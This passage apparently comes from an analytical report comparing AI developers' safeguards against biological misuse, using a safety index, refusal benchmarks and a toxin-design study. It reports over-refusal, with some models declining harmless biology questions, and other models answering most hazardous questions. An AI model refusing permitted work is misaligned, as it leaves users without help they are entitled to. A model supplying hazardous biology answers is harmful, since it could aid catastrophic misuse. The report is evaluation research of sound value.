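The index itself grades companies much more broadly, on 37 indicators that include whistleblowing policies and military work. Seven outside experts judged nine companies using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Out of a maximum of 4.3, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01, Meta 1.32, Z.ai 0.88, xAI 0.65, DeepSeek 0.47 and Mistral 0.33.

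Apart from xAI, the companies with the most documented safeguards also have the highest scores. But companies that publish a lot do better in both the grades and the table, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice. The index can also be out of date. It assessed xAI on its August 2025 framework, although xAI had published a newer version that December.

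### Tests of hazardous biology questions

Testing models directly depends less on what companies choose to publish. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) put 542 biology questions to 52 models from ten developers. Specialists with doctorates wrote the questions and judged that models should answer 144 of them for ordinary users and refuse the other 398, because those answers could help someone cause a catastrophe or misuse risky research.

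The team asked each question ten times, without jailbreaks. Three other language models judged whether each answer contained the requested information. The team counted refusals from either the model or a filter in front of it. In July 2026, the team retested four of the models.

| Developer and model | Hazardous questions refused, first run | Hazardous questions refused, July 2026 | Harmless questions answered, first run |
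|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 86–89% |
| xAI, Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | 95–98% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | 98–100% |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | 98–100% |
| Z.ai, GLM 5.2 | 33.4% | – | 98–100% |
| Meta, Llama 3.3 70B | under 30% | – | 98–100% |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro | under 30% | – | 98–100% |
| Mistral, three models | 9.1–10.2% | – | 98–100% |

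Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of hazardous questions, the highest rate, and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6%, the lowest. Meta's result is for an older open-weight model, so it doesn't show how Muse Spark, the closed model that the index treats as Meta's flagship, would perform. Several AI firms helped fund BioTIER, though Marshall and colleagues say the funders had no part in writing the questions or analysing the results.

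The change in Gemini 3.1 Pro is the most informative. Google's API produced none of the model's refusals in May but almost all of them in July, probably because Google had put a new filter in front of the model or switched on an existing one. The model still answered nearly as many harmless questions as before. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 became more permissive over the same few weeks, but the paper doesn't explain either change.

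The index also reports results from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, on virology questions that experts had marked for refusal. Lower scores are better, so a score must be the share of questions that a model answered. The table compares these scores with those on HarmBench, which covers many kinds of harmful requests and has a best possible score of 1.

| Developer and model | HarmBench score | Hazardous virology questions answered |
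|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.94 | 42.3% |
| xAI, Grok 4.3 | 0.91 | 43.9% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 0.99 | 84.0% |
| Z.ai, GLM 5.1 | 0.80 | 98.4% |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 99.5% |
| Alibaba, Qwen3.6 Max | 0.99 | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro | 0.68 | 100% |
| Mistral, Large 3 | 0.47 | 100% |

Alibaba's Qwen tied for the best HarmBench score but answered almost every virology question. GPT-5.5 had a similar but smaller gap between the two tests. Training a model to refuse ordinary harmful requests evidently doesn't make it refuse expert questions about viruses, so those questions seem to need a separate safeguard.

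Refusal rates also depend heavily on the choice of questions. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 42.3% of these questions but refused 95.5% of BioTIER's hazardous ones. According to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, there is no agreed way to compare safeguards across models, and one model may have different safeguards on different platforms.

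### What a refusal rate leaves out

*RefusalBench* (Weidener and Brkić, 2026) tested 19 models on prompts written in sets of three, with each set describing the same kind of task at three levels of biological risk. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%, though a model can get a high rate by refusing indiscriminately.

They also measured how well each model separated risky prompts from harmless ones, using a statistic called Youden's J. In its simplest form,

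J = share of risky prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused

A model scores 0 if it refuses every prompt or none. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, although six models refused more prompts overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting risky prompts. It had probably become more likely to refuse harmless ones.

xAI's good results need some caution. It developed its internal biology test with SecureBio, the organisation behind BioTIER, so Grok may have had an advantage on BioTIER's questions. But a different team wrote RefusalBench, and Grok did well there too.

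Refusal rates also don't measure how much harm an answer could do. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models 631 prompts asking for toxin designs. They used software to estimate whether each answer contained a plausible protein that was likely to be toxic. They didn't make the proteins, so one that passed these checks might not work.

| Model | Prompts refused | Answers that passed every check, as a share of all prompts |
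|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 97.5% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.3% | 24.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.7% | 50.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 2.7% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0% | 24.4% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0% | 1.6% |

Mistral's small model refused nothing and still produced very few plausible toxins, because it was bad at designing proteins. Developers whose models can't do much harm have less reason to adopt safeguards, which could explain some of the differences in adoption. That reason doesn't apply to Gemini 3 Flash, which was permissive and also the most capable of producing sequences that passed the checks.

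OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss-120B's training text, but the model could still write toxin-like sequences. OpenAI may not have designed the filter to prevent that.

### Do commitments explain the differences?

More than a year after Anthropic first released a model with weapons classifiers, refusal rates for recent models on the same hazardous questions still ranged from about 10% to 95%. One would expect this variation from a safeguard that doesn't improve the product, and it looks unlike the convergence that happened with RLHF.

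The companies without documented classifiers probably had the money and skill to build one. Quan and colleagues fine-tuned a small biomedical language model to screen prompts before they reached the main model. This filter reduced the share of prompts that produced a plausible toxin to 0.5% or less for all 32 models, and the team reports that it still let harmless requests through. The filter covers only one kind of misuse, but a company that can train a large language model could easily build something similar.

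Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published safety frameworks. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Mistral and Alibaba have signed general pledges but haven't published frameworks of their own. In BioTIER, every model that refused more than half of the hazardous questions came from a company with a framework.

Claude Opus 4, which had ASL-3 protections, refused just over 90% of BioTIER's hazardous questions, while Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released on the same day without them, refused 28.1%. Comparing models from one company removes many of the other differences, so this gap is further evidence that the framework's threshold mattered.

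But refusal rates can also change greatly for other reasons. Neither Claude 3.5 Sonnet nor its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had ASL-3 protections, yet the first refused 98.3% of prompts in the toxin test and the second only 5.2%.

Google's low score in May is also consistent with its framework. Google had judged Gemini 3.1 Pro to be below the framework's critical level for CBRN weapons, although it applied some protections as a precaution.

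xAI fits less well. The index criticises its framework for not connecting safeguards to thresholds and for not saying who makes the decisions. Its bug bounty also excludes the model's behaviour, whereas Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Yet in May, Grok 4.20 refused more hazardous biology questions than GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. One possible reason is that xAI's framework sets a numerical limit for biological and chemical risks, which is rare. A narrow promise that staff can measure may affect a model more than a well-written policy without numbers.

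### Open weights, law and reputation

Unlike the other companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral have no frameworks and publish the weights of their best models. Their low refusal rates could therefore be due to the open weights rather than the lack of commitments.

OpenAI helps to separate these explanations because it makes both open and closed models. In BioTIER, its open-weight gpt-oss-120B refused 47.1% of hazardous questions, compared with 73.4% for GPT-5. In the toxin test, the gap was 2.7% to 97.5%. Open weights therefore seem to go with weaker refusals even at a company with a detailed framework. (Capability may have contributed, since OpenAI had judged that gpt-oss was below its High threshold.)

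Alibaba, by contrast, keeps the weights of its best models private and has no framework, according to the index. Its Qwen3.7 Max still refused at most half of BioTIER's hazardous questions, which suggests that closed weights alone aren't enough. This evidence is weaker because Marshall and colleagues list that model as open-weight.

The tests may also miss safeguards that open-weight developers have. Quan and colleagues ran the open models on their own machines, so a filter in DeepSeek's app could not have affected the results.

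Local law explains less. Mistral is based in the EU, which has one of the strictest AI laws, yet it came last in the index and refused about a tenth of BioTIER's hazardous questions. The EU's requirement that developers reduce serious risks may not apply to Mistral's models, and the European Commission couldn't enforce it until after these tests. China's filtering rules prioritize political content, so DeepSeek and Z.ai could comply with them even though their models answered virology questions.

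Company size doesn't explain much either. Google is far larger than Anthropic, but in May Gemini 3.1 Pro refused about half as many hazardous questions as Claude Opus 4.8.

Reputation is harder to test because nobody has a good measure of how much criticism a company expects or how much it cares. In a two-page summary of the index, the Future of Life Institute says that it wants to make safety practices comparable and so create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Only Meta's overall grade rose between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, so there is little sign yet that the pressure is working.

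xAI's experience also suggests that scandals have narrow effects. The outcry over Grok's sexualised images in January 2026 led to restrictions on images, but xAI had already described its biology filter in 2025.

Companies with frameworks also tend to have closed weights and highly capable models, and eight or nine companies are too few to separate the effects of these factors fully. The comparisons within Anthropic and OpenAI are more convincing than any ranking of companies, and they suggest that both the framework's thresholds and the decision to publish weights matter.

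### Do strict safeguards drive customers away?

If a company lost many customers because of strict safeguards, its competitors would have a good reason not to copy them. Leike gives an example from image generation in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. OpenAI launched DALL·E 2 with cautious safeguards that made some legitimate uses harder. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and became more widely used.

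Leike warns that this is only a correlation, because the products differed in several other ways. For example, people could download Stable Diffusion and run it on their own computers, which some users would have preferred even if DALL·E 2 had blocked nothing.

In 2026, however, strict classifiers seem to have been compatible with commercial success, at least for companies with some of the best models. Anthropic and OpenAI have kept growing commercially while running them, and Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public in the autumn.

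But growth doesn't show that the classifiers cost nothing. Suppose a lab's revenue would have tripled in a year without classifiers, and the classifiers reduced that revenue by a tenth. Revenue would still have grown by 170%, and the accounts wouldn't show the loss. Like the comparison with DALL·E 2, this evidence doesn't include the same product with different safeguards.

Better evidence would come from the customers most affected. Anthropic could compare how many biologists cancelled their subscriptions before and after it narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, but no such figures appear to be public. The available evidence is mostly complaints, along with Joseph Perla's report that his users wanted to rely less on Claude.

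BioTIER found that Claude Opus 4.7 answered only 78.7% of the harmless questions, while most of the 52 models answered more than 98%. The questions it wrongly refused were mainly on harmless subjects close to dangerous ones. A biosecurity student could get more help from a competitor, which is a reason to leave, but a programmer or a lawyer would probably never notice the difference. A lab can lose many of its virologist customers without much effect on its total revenue.

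How much a filter inconveniences customers also depends on how well the developer designs it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on hazardous questions rose by 28 percentage points between May and July, while its answers to harmless questions changed by no more than about two points. If Google can keep that up, fear of losing customers becomes a weaker reason for other developers to go without a filter.

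According to the index, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards in response to the risks from other developers' models. OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, avoid increasing the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than theirs. One of the index's reviewers said every developer had a similar condition, under which "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices".

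A developer that wanted to use such a condition could easily find a permissive competitor. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of BioTIER's 398 hazardous questions, and a group of six models answered only nine more. A lab that loosened its filter could argue that the information was already available elsewhere. That argument would be weaker if the lab's own model gave more accurate or useful answers, but BioTIER doesn't measure accuracy or usefulness.
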